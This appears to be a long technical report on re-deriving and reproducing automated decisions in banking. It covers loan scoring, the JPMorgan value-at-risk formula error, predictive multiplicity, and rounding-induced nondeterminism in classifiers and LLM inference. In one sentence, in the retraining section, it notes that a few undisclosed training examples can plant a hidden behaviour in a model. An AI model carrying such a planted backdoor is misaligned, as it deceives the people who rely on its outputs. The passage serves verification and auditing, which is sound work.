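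The model's log for one refused applicant shows a utilisation of 0.80, one missed payment and four years at her address. The reviewer computes

z = −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6

which gives a default probability of 0.354. This matches the recorded score and the refusal. The code and the parameters did what the documentation says they should, at least for this applicant, and a reviewer who stopped here would pass the decision.

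The reviewer then looks at the applicant's card statement, which is the source record. She owed $3,900 on a limit of $5,000, so her utilisation was 0.78. With this correct input, the bank's model gives z = −0.63 and a probability of 0.348, so it would have approved her.

Before calling the input faulty, the reviewer has to rule out a difference in dates. If the applicant owed $4,000 on the day of the decision and repaid $100 the following week, then 0.80 was correct. If the statement is from the right day, the reviewer follows the figure through each system between the card statement and the model to find where 0.78 becomes 0.80. In this example, the change happens in a data feed that rounds utilisation to one decimal place. The reviewer can confirm this by checking other applicants' records. A utilisation of 0.84 should also appear in the log as 0.80, while 0.30 should be unchanged.

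Reviewers can also use the formula to find who else the fault could have affected. Rounding to one decimal place moves utilisation by at most 0.05, so it moves z by at most 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. The cutoff of 0.35 corresponds to z = −0.619. Only applicants with a recorded z between about −0.694 and −0.544 (a recorded probability between 0.333 and 0.367) could have received the wrong decision. The bank can list all of them and check their statements. Some will be people it should have refused, because rounding utilisation down, for example from 0.84 to 0.80, makes an applicant look safer than she is.

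The two probabilities in the example differ by less than 0.007, so a tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted the error even though the error reversed the decision. The reviewer should therefore require the same decision as well as a similar score. For a formula this simple, two correct implementations should agree to ten digits or more, so any difference larger than the rounding in the stored score needs an explanation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to put standards for acceptable discrepancies into their policies. Without a standard set in advance, a reviewer could choose a tolerance wide enough to excuse almost any difference.

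### Tracing a difference to its cause

Reviewers do not always have a log of the model's inputs. Without one, this reviewer would know only that the z implied by the recorded score is about 0.03 higher than the z calculated from the source data. Rounded utilisation would explain the difference, but so would a constant of −1.97 instead of −2.0, or a utilisation weight of 1.54 instead of 1.5. The reviewer could tell these explanations apart by comparing several applicants, because each fault produces a different pattern of errors across them.

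| Fault | Recorded z minus re-derived z |
|---|---|
| Utilisation rounded to one decimal place | +0.03 at a utilisation of 0.78, −0.06 at 0.84, zero at 0.30 |
| Constant of −1.97 instead of −2.0 | +0.03 for everyone |
| Utilisation weight of 1.54 instead of 1.5 | About +0.031 at 0.78, +0.034 at 0.84, +0.012 at 0.30 |
| Code that ignores missed payments over a year old | −0.4 for each payment ignored, zero for other applicants |
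| Override by a loan officer | Zero for everyone, but the bank's decision differs from the model's verdict |

These patterns are easier to see in z than in the probabilities. A wrong constant shifts everyone's z by the same amount, but it shifts a probability near 0.35 much more than one near 0.02.

When the reviewer thinks they have found the cause of the differences, they correct it and recompute every affected case. If any differences remain, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The error may also be in the reviewer's own code, which is new and probably causes a good share of the first mismatches.

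### What sixty matches out of sixty prove

Suppose a reviewer draws 60 decisions at random, traces the inputs to their sources, and re-derives all 60 correctly. The bank may still have made a lot of mistakes. If a fraction e of all its decisions are wrong, the probability that a sample of 60 contains none of them is (1 − e)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 4.9%. If the bank made 10,000 decisions, nearly 490 could be wrong at that rate. A single mismatch in the sample would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

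Lowering the limit requires a much larger sample. With no mismatches, a reviewer needs 299 decisions to get the limit below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%, and few reviewers will trace the source documents for that many loans.

Reviewers can check the code without sampling, because once they have written an implementation, computing ten thousand scores takes about as long as computing sixty. If the model's log is complete, they can recompute every decision the bank made and find any error in the formula or the parameters that affected at least one of them. Comparing the logged inputs with card statements and payslips is slow, so a sensible reviewer samples only for that step, and the 4.9% limit then applies to errors in the data.

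A random sample is also poor at finding faults that affect few people. If the rounding error reversed 1% of the bank's decisions, a sample of 60 would include none of the reversals 55% of the time, since 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55. The rounding alters most applicants' utilisation, so the reviewer might still notice it, but only if they check the inputs as well as the decisions. Taking extra cases near the cutoff would help, provided the reviewer reports the error rate for those cases separately.

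The sample also doesn't help with a model that no reviewer looks at. Banks rate each model's risk and use the rating to decide how often to validate it, so a business unit can avoid scrutiny by getting its model a low rating. The IIA tells auditors to check that nobody has underrated a model to avoid scrutiny.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had made the trades. That January the office had started using a new model to calculate its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only a small share of days. According to the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office's value-at-risk had been over its limit that month, and the new model cut it from $132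 million to $66 million. The bank published an average of $67 million for the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* argued that if banks would not be more open about value-at-risk, regulators should force them to be.

The bank's own task force published its report in January 2013. According to the summary in Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), a formula error in a spreadsheet lowered the value-at-risk. The formula measured changes in certain rates, including the default rates implied by market prices. It should have subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided the result by the average of the two rates, but it divided by their sum instead.

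If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct calculation divides the change by the average of the two rates, giving 4 / 102, or about 3.9%. The spreadsheet would divide by their sum, giving 4 / 204, or about 2.0%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so this error halves every calculated change and makes a portfolio look much safer than it is.

The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not say how much this reduced the value-at-risk, whether the error affected every instrument, or when it entered the spreadsheet. The error may not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model also used a different method. The unit had wanted a replacement because it believed the old model overstated the risk, so the figure would probably have fallen even without the mistake.

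The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, had approved the model. They knew that staff operated it by "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another" (task force report, quoted in Dolfing, 2024), and they considered the process error-prone. The unit promised to automate it, but the validators didn't check whether it had. They also asked for only limited back-testing and didn't notice that the unit was pricing its positions with a different program from the one they had approved. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because of pressure from the unit.

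The developer was in a weak position too. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, Insider Monkey's summary of the Senate findings, describes an analyst who felt rushed, worked for the traders and had never built a value-at-risk model before. According to the Senate report, the model "included flawed and untested components".

Re-derivation would have exposed the formula error quickly, provided that the documentation specified the average, whereas re-running the spreadsheet would have reproduced it. A validator with an independent implementation would have found every change in a rate to be exactly twice the spreadsheet's figure. One instrument on one day would have been enough to show the discrepancy, and the constant ratio of two would have made the error easy to diagnose.

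Back-testing would have taken longer to reveal the error. JPMorgan reported value-at-risk at the 95% level, so losses should have exceeded it on 5% of days. If the figure was half what it should have been, and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would have exceeded it on about 21% of days. The bank could notice four or five such days in a month instead of one, but only after relying on the model for several weeks.

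Re-derivation might not have caught the error, for two reasons. The spreadsheet may have been the only full description of the method, in which case a validator would have had to copy the formula along with its mistake. Someone may also have introduced the error after the approval, since the task force found that staff often changed the formulas and code. In that case, only a validator who repeated the re-derivation after the change would have found it.

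Even a perfect re-derivation would not have tested the model's assumptions. PFI's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* criticised the unit for relying on the normal distribution, which makes extreme losses on credit derivatives look far rarer than they are. The head of the unit described one day's loss as an eight-standard-deviation event, which under that distribution should happen once in several trillion years. An independent implementation with the same assumption would have reproduced the bank's output. Finding this fault is part of evaluating conceptual soundness.

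On 14 January 2013, JPMorgan Chase agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The bank said in a securities filing that many of the actions the orders required matched its task force's recommendations. According to Dolfing, it paid $1.02 billion in penalties later that year, including $300 million to the OCC for failures in oversight and risk management.

A value-at-risk calculation still counts as a model under the 2026 American guidance because it rests on statistical theory. But the step that went wrong at JPMorgan was a subtraction and a division, simple spreadsheet arithmetic that the guidance now excludes. A bank that exempts its simple spreadsheets should make sure that none of them feeds a model.

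### Where re-derivation fails without AI

Many systems store only the current value of each field, so historical data is lost. If the applicant in the loan example has since moved house and paid off her card, a reviewer who looks her up two years later will find her new address and a utilisation of zero. The reviewer could still use the model's log, if the bank kept it, to check the arithmetic, but not to check whether the utilisation was correct in the first place. The European Commission expects banks to adjust their capital calculation conservatively when a rating is more than twelve months old, and a reviewer can't check this if the bank has overwritten the date of the rating.

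**Unsaved simulation seeds.** Some conventional models use random draws. Suppose a bank simulates 10,000 possible years for a loan portfolio and finds that it loses more than $50 million in 200 of them, or 2%. The standard error of this estimate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014

or 0.14 percentage points. A reviewer without the random seed can't obtain the same 200 years. They could run millions of simulations and make their own estimate almost exact, but the bank's recorded figure would still contain its original noise. The reviewer therefore has to accept any difference of up to about 0.27 percentage points. A coding error that raised the true figure from 2.0% to 2.2% would usually go unnoticed.

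Saving the random seed may not be enough to let a reviewer re-derive the output, because the reviewer's program may generate a different sequence of numbers from the same seed or use the numbers in a different order. It's better to save the random numbers themselves if the bank has room to store them.

A reviewer may find that a bank approved a loan with a default probability of 0.354, above the cutoff of 0.35. A loan officer may have overruled the model, for a good reason or as a favour, or the bank may have used a different cutoff that month. If the bank didn't document the reason, the reviewer can re-derive the default probability but not the decision to approve the loan.

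Banks also adjust the output of whole models by judgement, for instance by adding 0.01 to every default probability when they expect a recession. That would raise a probability of 0.348 to 0.358 and turn an approval into a refusal. The OCC's handbook called for banks to provide results both with and without such adjustments. If a bank stores only the adjusted figure, a reviewer can't tell a deliberate adjustment from a mistake in the code.

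Banks buy many models from vendors who don't disclose how the models work. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that a bank might not have full access to a vendor's code and might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Neither method can confirm that the vendor's model calculated a particular customer's score correctly. The reviewer can check that the bank sent the right data and used the score it received, but has to trust the vendor's calculation.

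## Learned models with fixed parameters: what can be re-run and what cannot be re-derived

A reviewer can rebuild the loan formula from the previous section because it has only four parameters. A neural network passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums, and even a small one, with 667 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, has about 204,000 parameters. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A model with 300 trees, each up to six yes-or-no questions deep, can contain 300 × 63 = 18,900 questions.

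The documentation can describe the training data, the layout of the network and the fitting procedure, but a reviewer also needs the fitted parameters to compute an applicant's score. The stored parameter file is therefore both the specification and the thing under review. The loan formula's weights came from data too, but a reviewer can judge whether a weight of 1.5 on utilisation makes sense, which nobody can do for the eighty-thousandth weight in a network.

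A reviewer can still test the code around the parameters by writing a program that loads the file and computes the scores. If the production code puts an applicant's years at her address in the input meant for her years in her job, a reviewer who prepares the inputs from the documentation will get a different score. But the reviewer has to copy the parameters from the file, so the fitted part of the model can be re-run but not re-derived. In the loan example, a reviewer could detect the constant of −1.97 because the documentation gave −2.0. If a training bug left a network with bad weights, the reviewer's program would load the same weights and reproduce the recorded score exactly.

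### Training the model again

The nearest substitute is to train the model again on the same data and compare the results, which will usually differ. A neural network starts training from random weights and processes its examples in random order. Boosted trees often involve randomness too, because each tree may be trained on only a random selection of the data's rows and columns (*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2022). Saving the random seed helps, but results may differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU) even with identical seeds, according to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

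Rounding is another cause. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders. Training involves a huge number of such sums, each depending on earlier ones.

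Developers can prevent all this if they plan for it. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes training runs that gave identical parameters each time on the same hardware, which the researchers confirmed by comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from the parameters). In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.6 billion parameters, fixing the order of every sum and writing their own random number generator. As a result, anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the published numbers. Training this way took about five times as long as with standard software. That slowdown may shrink quickly, since *CertiSum* (2026) reports identical low-precision training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often faster than training in a common 16-bit format.

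Exact retraining proves that the declared data and code produced the file. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few undisclosed training examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. But exact retraining is still a form of re-running, so it repeats any mistakes in the original data and code. A reviewer who writes new training code will almost certainly end up with a different model.

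### Equally accurate models that disagree

That different model may be about as accurate on average and still give different predictions for some individuals, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. If two models are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree on 20% of people.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) used data on criminal reoffending to popularise the idea that models with similar error rates can make conflicting predictions. A model with an error rate within one percentage point of the best model's gave the opposite prediction for 17% of the people in the data. This is a worst case, because the researchers had searched for a model that disagreed with the best one as much as possible.

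More recent studies have measured how much models disagree without such a search. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks to diagnose medical images, in 20 groups of 50. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the most accurate network in their group. Yet the share of images on which a group's 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. Networks of more accurate designs generally disagreed less.

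Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found a milder problem in data from Catalan prisons. They built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy and fairness to predict which of 1,881 released inmates would return to prison. Two models picked at random agreed about an inmate 91% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated among people near the cutoff. This agreement is far above the minimum of 54% that their formula gives for 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of the models their search started from. Still, about 30% of the inmates would have had a different prediction from at least one of the 78. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the models produces, so that an arbitrary choice of model doesn't count against the inmate.

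Whether the disagreement matters also depends on who makes the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different past data, put over 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read the whole application and had no cutoff to apply. A bank that refuses everyone below a threshold has no comparable review, so the choice of model can change who is refused.

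Multiplicity makes a single retrained model weak evidence. If it approves an applicant whom the stored model refused, the stored model may be faulty, or good models may simply disagree about her. Training 50 models is more informative, if the reviewer has the resources. If all 50 refuse her, the refusal follows from the data and the design. If only 27 do, the random seed probably decided her case, and the bank should have trouble defending the refusal as a judgement about her. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right, though, since Lockfisch and colleagues found images that their networks consistently misdiagnosed.

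### How a rounding error changes a decision

Re-running the stored file avoids these problems but doesn't quite guarantee the original decision, because the file fixes the parameters *w* but not the execution conditions *c*. Different hardware or settings can round the same calculation differently.

Suppose a system selects anyone whose score s is at least the threshold t. On another machine the same person's score comes out as s + δ, where δ is the numerical error. The decision can change in two ways:

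- The person was selected and no longer is, so s ≥ t but s + δ < t. This means that 0 ≤ s − t < −δ.
- The person was not selected and now is, so s < t but s + δ ≥ t. This means that 0 < t − s ≤ δ.

In both cases

|s − t| ≤ |δ|

A decision can flip only if the error moves the score towards the threshold and is at least as large as the score's distance from it. Not every decision with a score within that distance will flip, because some errors move the score away from the threshold.

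The number of flips therefore depends on how many people score near the threshold. If a bank scores 10,000 applicants and about 200 of them fall in each interval of 0.01 around the threshold, an error of up to 0.0001 could change at most about four decisions, while an error of up to 0.01 could change about 400. As with the rounded utilisation in the loan example, a reviewer who knows the largest likely error can list every decision it could change, if the bank stored the scores as well as the decisions.

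### Zhang and Chu's experiment

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how large these errors are in practice by scoring 204,204 records from four public datasets. The tasks were to predict Californians' income, whether they had a job, whether a lender approved a mortgage, and whether a hospital readmitted a diabetes patient within 30 days. Zhang and Chu trained a logistic regression, a small neural network and a boosted-tree model for each task. They also used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a freely downloadable language model with 4 billion parameters. They gave it each record as text with a question, and calculated the score from the relative probabilities of two answer words. The hardware included ordinary processors and GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple.

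Zhang and Chu separate two tiers of change. Tier 1 leaves the parameter file identical and changes only the arithmetic. Its main example is TF32, a fast mode on NVIDIA GPUs. TF32 rounds numbers to 10 binary fraction digits before multiplying them, while normal 32-bit arithmetic keeps 23. Tier 2 covers the 16-bit and 8-bit configurations that companies use to run models cheaply. These can also round the parameters or use different software, so Zhang and Chu don't attribute their effects to arithmetic alone.

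The table shows how many of the 4-billion-parameter model's decisions differed from those it made in 64-bit arithmetic, and the computing resources each option used on an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

| Configuration | Decisions changed, of 204,204 | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 (Tier 1) | 41 | $9.81 |
| 16-bit, BF16 (Tier 2) | 586 | $5.63 |
| 8-bit, FP8, in the vLLM serving software (Tier 2) | 3,654 | $12.40 |

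Strict 32-bit arithmetic also changed nothing on the two other GPUs where Zhang and Chu tried it. They ran each of these configurations twice and got the same decisions both times, so the differences in the table come from the configurations, not from chance variation between runs.

On NVIDIA's RTX 4090, TF32 changed 39 decisions, almost the same number as on the H100. But of the 58 people whose decision changed on at least one GPU, only 22 were affected on both. Some overlap is inevitable because only people near the threshold can have their decision changed, and Zhang and Chu calculated that chance would produce about 14 shared cases. The mortgage data accounted for most of the overlap beyond that. A reviewer who re-runs disputed decisions on a different GPU could therefore find about the right number of changes but misidentify many of the people affected.

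The number of flips depended heavily on the type of model. Logistic regression and boosted trees had none in Tier 1. Trees only compare numbers and add up the results, and TF32 doesn't apply to a calculation with a single output, such as a logistic regression. The small neural network had five flips under TF32 and 44 under the default setting of Apple's machine-learning software. On the employment task, all 31 flips under Apple's setting went in the same direction, because that setting cuts off digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

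These numbers are small compared with the effect of retraining. When Zhang and Chu retrained the small network with a new seed, between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions changed, depending on the task, compared with at most 0.04% under any Tier 1 change. But while a bank knows when it has retrained a model, it may not know that the model's arithmetic has changed, because TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime, two common software packages, turn on TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs. A model documented as 32-bit may therefore not be running in 32-bit arithmetic.

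### A fairness test that changed its result

Zhang and Chu also asked whether these flips could change the conclusion of a fairness audit. In their clearest case, Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters, predicted whether each of 20,000 people had a job. The audit compared men and women, and allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points on each of two measures. *Demographic parity* compares the shares of men and women who the model predicts have jobs. *Equalized odds* makes the same comparison separately among people who had jobs and people who didn't, and takes the larger gap.

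In strict 32-bit arithmetic, the model selected 45% of people and failed both tests, with gaps of 5.67 and 5.15 points. In the 8-bit configuration, it selected 54% and passed both, with gaps of 4.17 and 3.94 points.

These results do not show that the 8-bit version is fairer. It raised 84% of the scores, which had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed demographic parity with a gap of 5.41 points. It still passed equalized odds, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. When they weighted the records to represent California's population, the 32-bit version passed equalized odds as well. Its original failures were also marginal. The 95% sampling interval for its demographic-parity gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so it could easily have passed on another sample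 of people.

Zhang and Chu say their results do not show that ordinary changes of precision routinely reverse audits, and the Tier 1 results contradict that idea. None of the 312 audit verdicts at stake in Tier 1 changed in the planned tests. With population weights, one did, when a gap of 4.999 points became 5.01 on one GPU and 5.03 on another. No configuration in either tier changed a result under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that flags a group's selection rate if it is below 80% of the highest group's.

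The experiment has other limits. The smaller language model was barely better than chance at predicting readmissions, and it selected fewer than 0.1% of people on the employment task. Zhang and Chu did not study any system in use and do not claim that anyone was harmed. The results are fairly reassuring for someone reviewing a whole model, but less so for someone reviewing one refusal near the threshold, because that decision can depend on the GPU even when every group statistic stays the same.

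### What a reviewer must freeze

Zhang and Chu propose an *audit stability protocol*. Before any scoring, the auditor declares the groups, the tests, and the acceptable execution conditions. These must include the conditions in actual use, strict 32-bit arithmetic, and a high-precision reference. The auditor chooses the conditions because a company could otherwise look for hardware on which its model passes.

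The auditor then checks that each machine is using the intended arithmetic, for example by multiplying two known matrices and comparing the answer with the 64-bit result. On the NVIDIA GPUs, the error was more than a hundred times larger under TF32 than in strict 32-bit mode. The auditor scores every record at least twice under each set of conditions and reports the full range of every statistic. In the employment audit, the demographic-parity gap ranged from 5.67 to 5.68 points in Tier 1, a failing result throughout. With the Tier 2 configurations included, the gap ranged from 4.17 to 5.68 points, and the verdict depends on the configuration. The auditor must therefore either audit the configuration in actual use or narrow the list, and must state which it did.

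The protocol is demanding, and all of Zhang and Chu's own records are incomplete by its standard because they did not record the version of the GPU's low-level calculation software in any run. They also note that American guidance on bank models doesn't mention numerical precision.

For an individual decision, a reviewer needs the bank to have kept the following.

| What to keep | What it allows a reviewer to do |
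|---|---|
| The parameter file and its hash | Confirm that the model in use is the one the validators approved |
| The inputs, and the code that prepares them | Find errors outside the fitted parameters |
| The unrounded score, the threshold and the rule for ties | Tell whether the decision was close enough to flip |
| The hardware, software versions, precision and batching | Recreate the original arithmetic |
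| The training data, code and random seeds | Retrain the model and see whether others like it agree |

The rule for ties matters because low-precision scores often land exactly on the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic on the H100, 147 of the smaller language model's income scores did so. Counting them as refusals instead of approvals would have raised the number of changed decisions on that task from 176 to 241. Batching also matters because it can alter the order of the sums, and it causes more trouble when a language model writes text.

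For boosted trees and logistic regression in 32-bit arithmetic, the first three rows are probably enough to reproduce a decision. A neural network also needs the hardware and software details, at least for cases near the threshold. These are the hardest to keep, because a bank is unlikely to have a working 2026 GPU when someone disputes a thirty-year mortgage in 2040. Strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions on every machine Zhang and Chu tried, so a bank could use it to record a second score at the time of the decision. On the H100, it took more than four times the computing time of TF32. To avoid rescoring everyone, Zhang and Chu suggest measuring the largest numerical error on a sample and rescoring only the people whose scores are within that distance of the threshold. They haven't tested this.

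## Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

Zhang and Chu used their language models as classifiers and took a single score for each person. Most businesses use a language model to write answers, which means running the whole calculation again for every token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a rounding error can change the result at any of 1,000 steps.

### From prompt to answer

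A server first processes all the tokens in the prompt, a stage called *prefill*. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, for how well it would continue the text. The software converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This second stage, *decode*, continues until the answer is complete.

Two runs can part at the moment of picking. The probability of token i is

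pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is its logit and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. Suppose a loan prompt leaves only two plausible tokens, "approve" with a logit of 2 and "refuse" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model approves in 73% of runs, and at 0.5 it approves in 88%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest logit.

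Temperature zero therefore removes the random draws u, but the model's answers can still vary because the logits depend on the execution conditions c. In an experiment published in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

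### Three numbers in two orders

A model's logits come from very long sums, and, as in training, the order of addition affects the rounding. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 binary fraction digits. Between 1 and 2, it can store only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

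(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first line, the small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second, each small number is added to the 1 separately and is less than half a step, so the total rounds back to 1 each time. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that differences in when a GPU's parallel cores finish are mostly not why the order of addition changes, although this is a popular explanation. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise reports that whole language models give identical outputs when the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stay the same, except with certain routines for compressed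 models.

### Other people's requests

Other work on the server changes the order of the arithmetic. The server keeps adding new requests to its batch and dropping finished ones. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide up their work according to the size of the batch.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers for each request on a GPU with two processors. With only one request, the kernel splits the sum to keep both processors busy and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and calculates a + b + c + d from left to right. Each method always gives the same result for the same numbers, but the two methods' results can differ.

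If a bank sends the same loan application to a hosted model at 3 a.m. and at noon, the server will probably process the two requests in batches of different sizes, and the bank has no way to see those sizes. Thinking Machines Lab considers varying load the main reason nearly all hosted models give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero.

Servers also store the results of processing text, so that a later prompt with the same beginning can skip that part. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can also change how the sums are grouped. A reviewer's re-run may therefore differ from the original simply because the server still has results stored for part of the prompt.

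### Experts and low precision

Many large models are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer contains many sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can send a token to a different one, which may turn a difference in the last digit into a much larger one. Some designs also limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process. Another customer's text can then displace a token from its highest-scoring expert, so the answer depends on what the other requests contain as well as how many there are.

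There is little evidence on how much the experts in a mixture-of-experts model contribute to this variation. Xin and colleagues found that the settings of the kernel for experts also depend on batch size. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, all 18 settings they compared with the standard deterministic one gave identical results.

Low precision makes rounding errors larger, and it can let one request directly affect another. Some 8-bit configurations scale all the numbers in a batch by a common factor, so a request with unusually large values changes the rounding for the other requests.

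### How one token changes the rest

Most rounding errors don't change the output because the most probable token is well ahead of the second. They can change it when the two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model on one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the two runs therefore produced different words, and the model continued from a different text in each.

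Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server that batched requests arriving at six per second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

Long answers are therefore much harder to reproduce than short ones. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, an answer of 500 tokens would contain a flip about 5% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. *Reasoning models* are the most exposed to this problem because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The older language models that banks used for picking out names in documents make a single pass and generate no text, and *From Accuracy to Auditability*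 (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as almost perfectly reproducible.

### How often the final answer changes

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero. They ran each model under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, across these configurations.

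| Model | BF16 | FP16 (10 fraction digits) | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. But over 90% of its answers to those 500 problems still diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the memory and time needed.

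Xin and colleagues gave two larger models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero and changed only the load, sending first eight problems at a time, then 64, then all of them at once. The wording changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. The final answer changed on 33 and 16 problems, respectively. Each model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, so the average hid the individual changes, as it does with threshold flips in fixed classifiers.

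Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that a difference matters only if it reaches something a later step uses, so identical text is the wrong requirement. By that standard, 757 of the 790 changes in wording were harmless. That standard is reasonable for arithmetic, but a bank may give the model's wording to an applicant as the reason for a refusal. Zhou and colleagues count a decision as reproducible if separate runs would support the same decision, such as a credit denial with the same reasons. A bank that relies on the model's stated reasons therefore also has to check whether they stay the same across runs.

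### Han's tests on financial decisions

Han tested reproducibility on 32 invented cases in credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio management. Han measured it as the share of runs that gave a case's most common verdict, averaged over all cases. In one test, Han ran a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on a local machine five times per case. The ten-agent version passes reports through a series of model calls, and only the last call gives a verdict.

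| Version | Temperature zero, varied seeds | No temperature sent, varied seeds | Neither sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.831 |
| Ten agents | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.744 |

Thirteen of the 32 cases received more than one verdict in five runs, even though the score was 0.912. With ten agents, 21 cases did. A system that chose between two verdicts by tossing a coin would score about 0.69 on this measure, so the scores for ten agents are poor.

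Han varied the seeds on purpose, so the middle column of scores measures how much the verdict depends on the random draws. It doesn't show whether a bank could reproduce its verdict from a recorded seed, though on a local machine it probably could. Leaving the seed out gave worse scores than varying it, even though both give every run new draws. The reason is unclear, and the gap may be partly chance.

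Even local models sometimes produced different outputs for the same case at temperature zero. When Han used ten agents with an 8-billion-parameter model, two runs of the same case agreed on the verdict 91% of the time but produced identical text throughout only 45% of the time.

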